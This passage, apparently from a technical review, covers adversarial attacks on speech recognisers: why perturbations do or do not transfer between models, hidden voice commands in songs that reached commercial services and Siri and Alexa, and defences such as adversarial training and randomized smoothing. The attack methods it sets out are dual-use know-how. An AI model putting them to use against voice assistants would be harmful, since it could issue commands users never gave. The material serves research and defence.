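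The control-signal explanation does not apply to the untargeted attacks on DeepSpeech and wav2vec 2.0. Both models use CTC, so there is no end token to trigger, and the attackers added the perturbations to the speech instead of playing them first. Neekhara and colleagues' perturbation was also quiet, with a peak 32 dB below that of the speech. The evidence for directions that many recordings share is fairly strong for errors of any kind but much weaker for chosen sentences, because the successful targeted perturbations were louder or the phrases were short.

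## Whether different models share adversarial directions

A perturbation computed on one model sometimes misleads another, which researchers call transfer. Attackers who can't see inside a commercial recogniser depend on it, but it also seems to offer a way to test the geometry of adversarial regions. Abdullah and colleagues describe a common explanation for transfer between image classifiers, which is that each model misclassifies such a large volume of the input space that the volumes for two models overlap. By that reasoning, if adversarial regions around speech have many dimensions, adversarial recordings should often transfer too.

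### Overlap without transfer

The linear calculation for many rooms and recordings also applies to two models, and it shows a gap in this prediction. Here ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients at the same recording, and the smallest successful perturbation is assumed to have the same amplitude for both. A perturbation that misleads both models needs √(2/(1 + ρ)) times that amplitude. One made with the first model alone needs 1/ρ times that amplitude to mislead the second. The last column assumes a permitted size 20 dB above the smallest successful perturbation, which gives each model 100 perpendicular adversarial directions.

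| Cosine between the two gradients | Extra amplitude to mislead both models | Extra amplitude for an example made with one model to mislead the other | Perpendicular directions that mislead both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perpendicular) | 3.0 dB | never works | 50 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 dB | 40 dB | 50 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 dB | 20 dB | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 dB | 6 dB | 75 |
| 1 (identical) | 0 dB | 0 dB | 100 |

Two models with unrelated weaknesses can therefore share 50 adversarial directions even though no example made with one model misleads the other, because the first model's gradient doesn't lead the attacker to the shared directions. Failed transfer doesn't show that adversarial regions are small, or that they don't overlap. Successful transfer is more informative, because at moderate loudness it requires the two gradients to be related.

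For speech, targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer, because a model that the attacker never used must output every word of the chosen sentence.

### Failures between identically trained recognisers

For their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues trained nine DeepSpeech models on the same audiobooks, changing only the random seed. They took 98 recordings that all the models transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to get them transcribed as eleven target phrases, such as "delete my messages". They kept 17,243 adversarial examples, including quiet ones and louder ones that the attacked model transcribed with high confidence. None produced its target phrase on another model, even among that model's ten most likely transcripts.

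Using the same seed for every model made no difference. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to the graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so even identical training leads to different decision boundaries. They also tried projected gradient descent (PGD) because it can go well past the decision boundary, where Carlini and Wagner's attack stops. With the change to each sample limited to 5%, PGD produced 239,968 confident examples, and again none transferred.

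These totals overstate the evidence because many of the examples are successive versions from the same search. The first set covers at most 1,078 pairs of recording and phrase, and the second at most 882. Still, if the pairs were independent, a true transfer rate above about 0.3% would probably have produced at least one success.

Abdullah and colleagues then tried the easiest targets they could find, the transcripts that the model ranked second and third for the original recording, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". The second-ranked transcript transferred in 6.5% of cases with low distortion and 40% with high distortion, and the third-ranked in 3% and 31%. They sorted the examples by distortion but gave no figures in decibels. Louder examples lie further past the boundary, so they can still work on a model whose boundary is in a slightly different place. Identically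 trained recognisers evidently do share adversarial directions when the change to the transcript is small.

### Six factors that reduce transfer

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed one part of a recogniser at a time to find out why whole phrases fail to transfer (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, 2022). With DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, that identifies a single spoken number from one to nine. For each version, they trained five copies with identical settings. They altered recordings of each number so that one copy would identify them as each of the other numbers, then checked whether the other four copies gave the chosen number too.

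| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Input type: pictures of handwritten numbers instead of sound | 19% |
| Spectral features: trainable layers instead of a fixed calculation | 60% |
| Recurrent network: a convolutional layer instead | 88% |
| Output type: one label for the whole recording instead of a character for each frame | 99% |
| Vocabulary: 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
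| Sequence length: four numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |

The fixed calculation that compresses each frame's spectrum into a short list of numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, hinders transfer somewhat, and the recurrent network hinders it more. Transfer improved most when the model output a single label instead of a string of characters. A recogniser that assigns a character to each frame can turn one word into another by getting only a few frames wrong, so there are many ways for the outputs of two copies to differ.

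With 30 words, part of the fall may instead have happened because the copies agreed less often on ordinary recordings. They agreed on 87% of them, compared with 92% for the original version.

The figure for four numbers is close to what we would expect if each number transferred independently. At 42% per number, all four would transfer 3.1% of the time. At the same rate per word, a sentence of 15 words, which Abdullah and colleagues cite as the average length in English, would transfer about twice in a million attempts. Models could therefore share a good deal for single words even though no whole phrase transferred in the survey, but full-size DeepSpeech models may share much less than these small copies do.

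In the picture experiment, Abdullah and colleagues strung the pixels of each picture into one long signal and processed it the same way as sound. When they instead trained an ordinary image network of similar size on handwritten numbers, every adversarial example transferred. The obstacle to transfer is therefore more likely to be the way recognisers process their input than anything about sound itself.

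Abdullah and colleagues did not limit the size of the perturbations in the speech experiments, so some of the differences in the table may come from louder perturbations. The ranking may also differ in full-size recognisers. Removing the recurrent network had the second-largest effect on the small model, but no examples transferred between full-size recognisers that had no recurrent network. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognisers would probably resist targeted transfer, because the parts that hinder it are also needed for accuracy.

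### Recognisers that learn from unlabelled speech

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found an exception in models that use self-supervised pretraining, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. These models first learn from speech without transcripts by predicting hidden parts of a recording, and then learn to transcribe.

The attack searched for perturbations that worked on large versions of both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. It ran for 10,000 steps and switched off random parts of both networks to keep the perturbation from relying on details of either. Olivier and colleagues used a third model to choose which version of the perturbation to keep. They applied the attack to 85 recordings of read English, using real sentences of similar length as targets, and tested the results on twelve other models. The average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 30 dB.

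| Recognisers that played no part in the search | Targeted success, by word | Word error rate (capped at 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six models pretrained on similar audiobooks | 50–81% | 100% |
| WavLM, pretrained on audiobooks and other speech | 22% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on Common Voice | 20% | 100% |
| Four models without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

Targeted success here is 100% minus the word error rate measured against the target. A score of 81% therefore means about one error for every five words of the target, not that 81% of sentences were transcribed perfectly. The survey counted only perfect transcripts, so its zeros are not directly comparable with these scores. A language model that corrects unlikely word sequences also raised the attack's score by 8 to 17 points.

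Making the perturbations louder (22 dB instead of 30 dB) raised the targeted success rate on the pretrained models by a median of 10 percentage points. On the four models without self-supervised pretraining, the rate fell to between 1% and 4%. Their low scores at 30 dB may come almost entirely from chance matches between common words.

Olivier and colleagues then compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without pretraining, this time measuring the percentage of characters that matched. Two random sentences match in 15% to 20% of characters, so only scores above that range indicate success.

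| Model used to compute the examples | Success on other pretrained models | Success on models without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 25–47% | 7–11% |
| Not pretrained | 2–4% | 19–23% |

Low accuracy doesn't explain why the models without pretraining resisted the adversarial examples. They were less accurate, with error rates of 9% and 11% on ordinary speech, but pretrained models that had learned to transcribe from only one or ten hours of speech were no more accurate, and examples from the larger pretrained models still achieved 37% to 43% on those.

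Olivier and colleagues propose that this happens because pretrained models learn more of the same features. Speech is redundant, and a listener can follow it even when most frequencies are missing. A recogniser trained only on transcripts can therefore succeed with a subset of the features, and two such models may rely on different subsets. Pretraining, in which a model predicts hidden parts of the sound, requires nearly all of them. An attack that makes a model output a chosen sentence depends on many features at once, so it transfers only between models that have most of them in common.

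They tested whether more demanding targets transfer less, but did not measure this overlap directly. In one test, they trained five small recognisers from different random seeds, without self-supervised pretraining, and tried only to add the word "But" to the start of each transcript. At 30 dB, the attack transferred 18% of the time on average. In another, they tried to make an image classifier rank several wrong labels in a chosen order. Transfer exceeded 30% with one label and fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, with longer lists. The attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the model used to compute it.

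Transfer also depends on the strength of the search. With one source model and 1,000 steps, examples made on the large wav2vec 2.0 produced at most 17% of the target's words on any other model. Those examples scored 57% by character on the version pretrained on Common Voice, but examples made on that version scored 9% on the large model. The overlap, meaning the set of recordings that both models transcribe as the target, is the same in both directions, so the difference in transfer must come from the search.

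*Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, a later version of the paper, calls self-supervised learning "a major cause" of the transfer in its abstract. The first version called it "the main cause", but the weaker wording fits the evidence better.

### Errors of any kind across model families

Untargeted errors transfer even between recognisers with little common training. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested two Whisper models and three sizes of Speech2Text. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from many sources and Speech2Text from audiobooks, and neither had self-supervised pretraining. The table shows word error rates on 500 audiobook recordings at 30 dB, for an attack that doesn't alter any silence at the beginning or end.

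| Source of the perturbation | Whisper tiny | Whisper base | Speech2Text small | Speech2Text medium | Speech2Text large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean speech) | 6.0% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Whisper tiny | – | 48.1% | 27.1% | 20.5% | 18.7% |
| Whisper base | 51.2% | – | 28.3% | 21.8% | 19.5% |
| Speech2Text small | 24.9% | 19.5% | – | 49.3% | 37.5% |
| Speech2Text medium | 28.4% | 24.4% | 65.9% | – | 51.0% |
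| Speech2Text large | 36.1% | 29.7% | 59.3% | 62.4% | – |

White noise of the same strength barely changed the error rates, but perturbations from the other family raised them to 19–36%, and to 12–22% at 35 dB. The two families evidently share some adversarial directions, if any kind of error counts.

Different models don't share adversarial directions very much. Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper's base model directly and got an error rate of 80% at 40 dB. Perturbations made on other models had about three times that amplitude and did less damage to Whisper. Under the linear formula, this would mean a cosine below about 0.3 between the models' gradients, although the recordings and searches differed.

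Both families take the energy in 80 frequency bands as input and use Transformers, so their shared weakness may come from that design rather than from speech itself.

At 30 dB, the perturbations that Gao and colleagues made with Whisper damaged Speech2Text less than those of Olivier and colleagues did. Differences in the loudness of the perturbations may explain some of the gap. Olivier and colleagues allowed each sample to change by up to 0.015, and Gao and colleagues by up to 0.0035, yet both report about 30 dB for audiobook speech. Both figures cannot be right unless the two groups scaled the audio differently or the perturbations of Olivier and colleagues stayed well below their limit.

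### Commands hidden in songs

Chen and colleagues disputed the survey's conclusion that targeted examples almost never transfer. They used the same basic attack on DeepSpeech but added random noise during the search so the perturbation would not depend on fine details of the model. They hid ten commands in two-second song clips. Five transferred to Microsoft's speech service, and three of those also worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech.

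These perturbations were loud, with SNRs between about 4 and 12 dB, so their amplitude was between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the music's. Chen and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the command appeared anywhere in Microsoft's five most likely transcripts or DeepSpeech's ten. By this measure, 87 of 92 examples of "turn off the light" worked on Microsoft's service, but none worked on the other versions of DeepSpeech. The opposite result would be more likely if transfer depended on how similar two models are.

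Timing may help explain why some adversarial examples transfer and others don't. In clips of one or two seconds, DeepSpeech spaced the letters of a word much as it does for synthetic speech, but in four-second clips it squeezed them together. Chen and colleagues conclude that examples fail to transfer when they contain only weak features of the target phrase. A perturbation that does transfer may simply resemble someone saying the command.

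Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, build this resemblance into their attack, ZQ-Attack, which never queries the target system while computing a perturbation. It generates synthetic speech of the command, mixes it into a song, and searches for the lowest volume at which four open recognisers (two convolutional and two using Transformers) all transcribe the command. It then refines the perturbation on each recogniser in turn, limiting it more strictly in quiet parts of the song and keeping its spectral features close to those of the spoken command.

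| Systems attacked | Commands that succeeded | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 16 open recognisers, including four Whisper models | 10 of 10 on each | 19.7 dB |
| Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI services | 10 of 10 on each | 21.9 dB |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10 of 10 | 23.5 dB |
| Siri and Alexa, played aloud from about 10 cm | 10 of 10 on each | 15.8 dB |

A command counted as a success if at least one of its examples produced the exact words, so these figures don't show how often a single recording works. Fang and colleagues made ten examples of each command for Siri and Alexa and played each example up to three times. On average, 6.6 of the ten worked. The attack also succeeded with 20 other commands on all four services, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack failed on every service. These tests don't cover recognisers released in 2025 or 2026.

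People sometimes noticed the commands. Fang and colleagues asked 38 listeners whether they heard a normal song, noise or background speech. With headphones, listeners reported background speech in 46% of the altered songs and worked out 23% of the commands after hearing them twice. With a laptop's loudspeakers, the figures were 15% and 4%. Nobody reported speech in the original songs. Fang and colleagues also noticed that more accurate recognisers seemed easier to attack, which we would expect if those models were picking up real but faint speech. The experiment is good evidence that attacks can work on closed systems, but weaker evidence that the systems share adversarial directions around ordinary speech.

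The effect of adding source recognisers hints at how closely the models' gradients are related. Moving from one source recogniser to four raised the share of successful commands from 81% to 100% and the average SNR by 5.35 dB, while moving from two to four raised the SNR by 2.98 dB. Under the linear formula, combining gradients strengthens whatever they have in common, while the rest partly cancels. If the gradients are almost perpendicular, going from one model to four should raise the SNR by nearly 6 dB, and going from two to four by nearly 3 dB. The measurements are consistent with models whose gradients have only a small part in common, but they come from one song and ten commands, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

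### Separating common training from a property of speech

The targeted transfer that does occur could still be due to similar pretraining, similar design, or something about speech that any good recogniser has to learn. Olivier and colleagues' experiments support the pretraining explanation, but the highest scores all came from models pretrained on audiobooks like those used for the source models. WavLM was pretrained on the same audiobooks along with other speech, yet its score was close to that of the model pretrained only on Common Voice, so shared data may not be enough on its own.

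A better comparison would use three groups of recognisers, all with the same design and similar accuracy. Models in the first group would be pretrained on the same recordings. Those in the second would each be pretrained on a different collection, with no speakers or recordings in common, and those in the third would not be pretrained. For each pair of models in a group, researchers would choose a recording and a target sentence, then find the quietest perturbation that makes each model separately transcribe the recording as the target. They would then search for the quietest perturbation that works on both.

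Transfer tests do not search for a single perturbation that misleads both models. If the loss is roughly linear and the two models are equally easy to mislead, this joint perturbation should need at most 3 dB more than a perturbation for either model alone, however different the models are. A much larger increase would suggest that the regions for a chosen sentence are narrow and rarely overlap. An increase well below 3 dB would show that the models' gradients are related. If this happened only in the first group, the likely cause would be shared pretraining data. If it happened in all three groups, the cause would have to be either the models' design or speech itself. Repeating the experiment with recognisers of different designs would distinguish between these two causes.

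## Whether training and random noise can move the boundary away

Developers can't count on attacks failing to transfer, so they have to make the recogniser harder to mislead. A defence may move the decision boundary further from each recording. Under the linear formula, doubling that distance leaves a quarter as many perpendicular adversarial directions within a fixed size limit. A defence may also flatten the boundary, which removes the directions that exist only because the boundary bends. But some defences leave the boundary where it was and only make the gradient less useful for finding it, so attacks fail until someone finds a better way to search.

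### Training on the worst perturbations

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with the correct transcripts, solves one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The inner search looks for the most damaging perturbation of each recording, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The outer update then adjusts the parameters so that the model transcribes the altered recordings better. The search has to start again after each update because the old perturbations may no longer be the most damaging.

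Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) show in *TransferBreaker* that when the loss is close to linear and ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the worst loss is about L(f(x), y) + ε‖g‖, where g is the gradient. Adversarial training therefore makes the gradient smaller as well as keeping the ordinary loss low. The smallest successful perturbation has length γ/‖g‖, so halving the gradient doubles the distance to the boundary. In image classifiers, adversarial training also made the boundaries flatter.

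The inner search makes training much slower. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, trained models to recognise one word in a two-second clip. Ordinary training took about 18 hours, and adversarial training with five search steps took about 114. That is close to the sixfold increase we would expect from calculating six gradients per update instead of one.

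Longer recordings slow down each step, and strong attacks need far more than five steps. The 200-step attack on Whisper's medium-sized model took about two minutes per sentence. At that rate, one pass through the 281,000 audiobook recordings that Lu and colleagues used would take about 390 days.

In *MIXPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained five versions of a small recogniser that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Their method, mixPGD, searches for perturbations that both raise the CTC loss and move the model's output away from its output for the clean recording. Feature scattering, an earlier method, searches only for the second effect. The table shows word error rates (WERs) on audiobook speech. For the last column, the attacker computed the perturbations on a different recogniser.

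| Training method | Clean speech | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Transferred PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.8% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 46.4% |
| Single gradient step | 33.7% | 40.3% | 40.5% | 34.1% |
| PGD | 33.2% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 33.3% |
| Feature scattering | 30.0% | 45.3% | 47.6% | 58.7% |
| mixPGD | 29.0% | 35.3% | 35.4% | 29.4% |

Adversarial training prevented most of the damage and added between 0.2 and 4.9 percentage points to the error rate on clean speech. However, the perturbations were tiny, limited to 0.00004. Huq and colleagues don't make clear whether this limit applies to the audio samples or to the spectral features. If it applies to samples on a scale from −1 to 1, it is little more than one unit in a 16-bit file. The recogniser also got more than a quarter of words wrong before any attack, so the results may not carry over to more accurate models.

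Perturbations transferred from other models did more damage to the model trained with feature scattering than attacks with full access to it. An attacker with full access could also have used the transferred perturbations, so the direct attacks must have missed perturbations that work. Unless the figures contain a mistake, the training partly hid the gradient.

Adding ordinary noise to the training recordings takes much less computation but achieves less. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that it made Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack slightly less successful or made the attack need more noise. The gains were clearest for sequence-to-sequence models and minor for wav2vec and Transformer models. A model's accuracy on ordinary speech was not clearly related to its resistance to the attack.

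### Newer designs and extra tasks

Changing a recogniser's design might move the boundary without special training. Olivier and Raj compared seven recognisers in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022). They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 audiobook recordings, with up to 5,000 steps and three possible target sentences.

| Recogniser | WER on clean speech | Targeted success | Average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) |
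|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, encoder and decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB |
| Recurrent network, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, encoder and decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, three versions | 2.9–6.3% | 100% | 32–35 dB |

By this test, the older recurrent networks are much safer. The attack needed about 20 times as much amplitude on the most resistant model as on the least resistant one. But when Olivier and Raj used PGD to cause errors of any kind, the Transformers were more robust than the recurrent networks.

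The perturbations at 37 and 40 dB show that boundaries lie close to recordings in the Transformer models. The results for the recurrent networks are less conclusive, because the search may have failed to find nearby boundaries. Olivier and Raj suspect that the depth of encoder-decoder models hides their gradients. The two attacks also had different aims, so the recurrent networks might have distant boundaries for chosen sentences and close ones for other errors.

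*Hear No Evil* tested whether a recogniser becomes more robust when it learns several tasks at once. The model had one encoder and up to three outputs: a CTC output, a decoder that writes text piece by piece, and a classifier that distinguishes US from Indian accents. The attack used PGD to alter about 1,000 Common Voice recordings so that the model would transcribe them as meaningless target sentences. In the table, a high error rate against the target means the attack failed.

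| Outputs trained, and output used to transcribe | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC only | 38% | 15% | 7% |
| CTC and decoder, both used | 60–77% | 35–54% | 19–37% |
| Decoder only | 93% | 72% | 50% |
| All three, decoder used | 101% | 85% | 67% |

Adding CTC during training helped, but using it to transcribe made the model easier to attack. The study suggests this is because CTC tends to produce overconfident scores, which an attacker can exploit. Learning to classify accents did not harm transcription. A model with a decoder and an accent classifier had an error rate of 15.9% on ordinary speech, compared with 16.6% for the decoder alone.

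It isn't clear that the extra tasks moved the boundary. The perturbation could reach its maximum length of 2.0 in 40 steps of 0.05, so the later steps only improved its direction. The error rate for the most robust model fell by almost seven points between 1,500 and 2,000 steps, so the direction was still improving when the search ended. The extra tasks made the search slower, but a longer search might have erased much of the benefit.

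### A guaranteed radius from random noise

Randomized smoothing can prove that a boundary is far away, which no attack can do, however long it runs. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds separate random noise to each, runs the model on every copy and takes the most common answer. The noise in each sample comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a noisy copy yields the first with probability p, which is greater than ½. No perturbation shorter than

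R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can then change the most common answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The formula can be derived from the case of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a copy across it, and that part has a standard deviation of σ. If 99% of the copies stay on the correct side, the boundary must be 2.33σ away. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that a flat boundary is the worst case. With any other shape and the same p, an attacker has to move the recording at least as far before half of the copies give the wrong answer.

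In the five-second example, if σ is 0.01 on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1 (about 328 units in 16-bit audio), the added noise has a typical length of 0.01 × √80,000, or about 2.83. If p is 0.99, the guaranteed radius is only about 0.023. The perturbations it covers are about 42 dB quieter than the noise the model must tolerate.

With typical speech samples of 2,000 units, the noise has an SNR of about 16 dB, and the guarantee covers perturbations with an SNR of about 57 dB or higher. A perturbation at 40 dB has about seven times the amplitude the guarantee allows. Raising p to 0.999 lowers the required SNR by only 2.5 dB, and doubling the length of the recording raises it by 3 dB, because the radius stays the same while the L2 norm of the speech signal grows.

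The guarantee covers every direction at once. Within the radius, there are no adversarial directions to count.

### Combining many transcripts

The formula requires one answer to come up more than half the time, but long transcripts rarely repeat exactly. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) added noise 15 dB below the speech, and 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. Voting between whole transcripts is then hardly better than picking one at random.

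Olivier and Raj instead took a vote on each word, using an existing program called ROVER. It lines up the transcripts by when each word occurs and picks the most frequent word at each position. If the transcripts of three copies are "open the floor", "open a door" and "often the door", the result is "open the door", even though none of the three is entirely correct. They used 16 copies for each recording, since the voting time grows quickly with the number of copies and more than 50 would be impractical.

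The recogniser must also cope with the noise. On DeepSpeech2, a successor to DeepSpeech, noise with σ = 0.01 raised the error rate from 9.7% to 27%. Voting reduced this to 20%, and retraining briefly on noisy speech as well reduced it to 9%. For models that a developer can't retrain, Olivier and Raj put a noise-removing filter in front of the recogniser, which worked less well on DeepSpeech2. (Their text gives the noise levels as 0.1 and 0.2, but their tables give 0.01 and 0.02, which fit the reported SNRs better.)

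The next table shows results for 100 audiobook recordings. PGD was used to cause errors of any kind, and Carlini and Wagner's attack was used to produce a chosen sentence.

| DeepSpeech2 | WER, no attack | WER, PGD at 35 dB | WER, PGD at 25 dB | SNR needed for a chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 8% | 63% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Trained on noisy speech only, σ = 0.01 | 12% | 50% | 82% | 19 dB |
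| Trained, with noise and voting, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 59% | 14 dB |
| Trained, with noise and voting, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 60% | 8 dB |

With the full defence, the targeted attack needed 13 dB more noise at the lower setting and 19 dB more at the higher one. Under the linear formula, this would leave about one in 20 of the original perpendicular directions at the lower setting and one in 80 at the higher. Even with the extra noise, the attack's output had error rates of 8% and 6%, respectively, measured against the targets.

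Errors of any kind remained easier to cause. Olivier and Raj describe the defence as successful against all attacks with inaudible noise, but with the defence at its lower noise setting, a perturbation at 35 dB still more than tripled the error rate.

Their results also show that the proof covers much weaker perturbations than the targeted attack needed. At the lower setting, the added noise had an SNR of 10 to 14 dB for most recordings, so the attack needed a perturbation about as strong as the noise. A proof with p = 0.99 would cover perturbations only up to about 42 dB below that level. For perturbations between these two levels, neither the proof nor the attacks establish whether a recording is safe.

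Olivier and Raj turn the output into a yes-or-no answer so that the formula can apply to transcripts. They fix a reference sentence and a tolerance, such as a WER of 20%, and define p as the probability that a noisy copy's transcript stays within the tolerance. The two-class formula guarantees that, for any perturbation shorter than R, more than half of the noisy copies will still have transcripts within the tolerance. This guarantee covers the individual copies, not the transcript that ROVER assembles from them. It also allows errors within the tolerance, and one wrong word could change the meaning of a command.

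Estimating p with enough confidence takes tens of thousands of runs for each recording. Olivier and Raj did not have the computing time for this, so their measured gains are not certified.

### Noise in the waveform or in the features

Classifiers that output one of a short list of labels avoid the problem of varying transcripts, and researchers can calculate certificates for them. But a certificate applies only to the representation that received the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compared adding noise to the waveform with adding it to the features, using one-second spoken commands and five-second environmental sounds.

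Adding random noise to the waveform gives a guarantee about sounds that an attacker might add. If the noise is added to the features instead, the guarantee covers changes to the features. There is no fixed conversion between the two, because the same amount of added sound can change the features a great deal or hardly at all.

With σ = 0.02, the classifier gave correct and certified answers for 68.4% of the environmental sounds when the noise was in the features and 65.5% when it was in the waveform. The 68.4% figure does not measure how much sound an attacker can add without changing the classifier's answer. For spoken commands, the order reversed, with 91.6% for features and 92.1% for the waveform.

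At σ = 0.0025, the median radius for noise in the waveform was 0.007996 for both collections, but this figure depends more on the number of noisy copies tested than on the classifier. Park and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy copies of each clip. Even if all of them agree, the statistics support at most p = 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. The median clip reached this ceiling at every noise level, so the true radii may be larger.

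The same radius corresponded to an SNR of 84 dB for the commands and 91 dB for the environmental sounds. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in energy. The length of the clips accounts for all of it, because a five-second clip has five times the energy of an equally loud one-second clip, or 7 dB more. With the strongest noise, the SNRs were 66 and 73 dB, which still correspond to perturbations far quieter than those in successful attacks on recognisers.

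Clipping samples to the range from −1 to 1 after adding the noise, a routine processing step, lowered the certified accuracy for commands from 92.3% to 80.1%. Judging by the reported figures, the recordings had an average amplitude of about 1, so clipping removed part of the original sound and changed the waveform more than 200 times as much as the noise did. The certificate is still valid, but it applies to the classifier and the clipping step together.

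### Random responses in models of hearing

Noise can also be added inside the model. Dapello and colleagues did this in a network that classifies sound as one of 793 words. The network's first stage splits sound into frequency bands, as the ear does. They added random noise to that stage's output to imitate biological neurons, which respond slightly differently each time they receive the same stimulus. They compared this network with an adversarially trained one and an ordinary one.

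When the change to each sample was limited, random responses protected the model almost as well as adversarial training did. The largest perturbations used in adversarial training were about 40 dB quieter than the sound. The adversarially trained network was clearly more robust when the limit applied to the perturbation's total length instead. Training with random responses took no longer than ordinary training.

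Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off after training, which gave the attack an exact gradient. The network was still more robust than the ordinary one, so the noise had done more than hide the gradient. Leaving the noise on added further protection, even though the attack averaged the gradient over eight runs at each step.

To see how the networks resisted perturbations, the researchers made 50 perturbed versions of each of 100 clips and measured how widely the responses spread in each layer. In the adversarially trained network, the responses to different versions of a clip stayed close together by the last layers, so the perturbations had little effect. In the network with random responses, they spread widely, but so did repeated responses to the clean clip. A small perturbation left the response within the range that noise alone produces, which the later layers had already learned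 to treat as the same word.

A simple classifier could barely distinguish responses to clean clips from responses to slightly perturbed ones, which confirmed that the two overlap. It did better as the perturbations grew. More noise hides larger perturbations, but it also makes the responses to different words overlap. In the auditory network, robustness peaked when the noise was about as strong as the average response.

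The second network's geometry resembled that of the adversarially trained one when the noise was switched off. Training with noise therefore seems to teach the later layers to ignore small changes, while noise during use seems to add the overlap. These measurements describe the networks' internal responses, so they don't show how many adversarial directions remain around a clip. The task was also much simpler than transcription, because each clip had only one label.

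### Attackers who know the defence

A random defence is easy to overrate, because the gradient changes on every run and an attack that ignores this takes many useless steps. Olivier and Raj therefore averaged the gradient over 16 runs at each step. Where their noise-removing filter had no usable gradient, they calculated the gradient as if the filter left the sound unchanged. With their stronger defence at 35 dB, the WER was 29% under the ordinary attack and 34% under the attack that averaged the gradient, although the boundary was in the same place in both tests.

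The tests of Dompteur and of detectors also used attacks that took the filter or the detector into account. A defence that looks strong only against attacks that ignore it may not have moved the boundary.

Organisations often train a public recogniser further on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on the public model, with an SNR of at least 27 dB, and these raised the average WER of such private models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Their tests covered Polish, Portuguese and Arabic and four models, including two versions of Whisper.

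Ordinary adversarial training helped but left the error rate high. Nafez and colleagues then trained the private model on perturbations computed on the public one, which worked much better. In the linear approximation, this reduces the slope of the private model's loss in only one direction per recording, the one given by the public model's gradient. Ordinary adversarial training tries to reduce the slope in all directions, which Nafez and colleagues consider too demanding for a recogniser that has to output long sequences.

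But an attacker who knows the method can apply it to the public model with other recordings and compute perturbations on the resulting model. These perturbations still misled the private model. Nafez and colleagues then also trained on perturbations that combine the gradients of the public and private models. This gave better protection against informed attackers but made the model more vulnerable to the original attack. They recovered some protection against the original attack by adding a penalty that keeps the model's internal representation of an attacked recording close to the public model's representation of the clean one. The full method cut the average error rate under the original attack from 92.6% to 27.8%.

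Under the linear formula, blocking one direction achieves little when a region has many dimensions. If the permitted size is 20 dB above the smallest successful perturbation, the formula gives 100 perpendicular directions. A defence that removes the slope of the loss along one direction shrinks the gradient to √(1 − c²) of its original length, where c is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradient. The number of directions then falls to 100 × (1 − c²).

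| Cosine between the blocked direction and the gradient | Perpendicular directions left |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 1 | 0 |

Blocking one direction leaves no adversarial directions open only if the blocked direction lies within about six degrees of the gradient for every recording. If the boundary curves, as it does in image classifiers, other directions can stay open even when the blocked direction matches the gradient exactly. Adversarial training covers many directions at once, but only for perturbations within its size limit. Liao and colleagues got past that limit by rebuilding the speech instead of adding a small signal to it.
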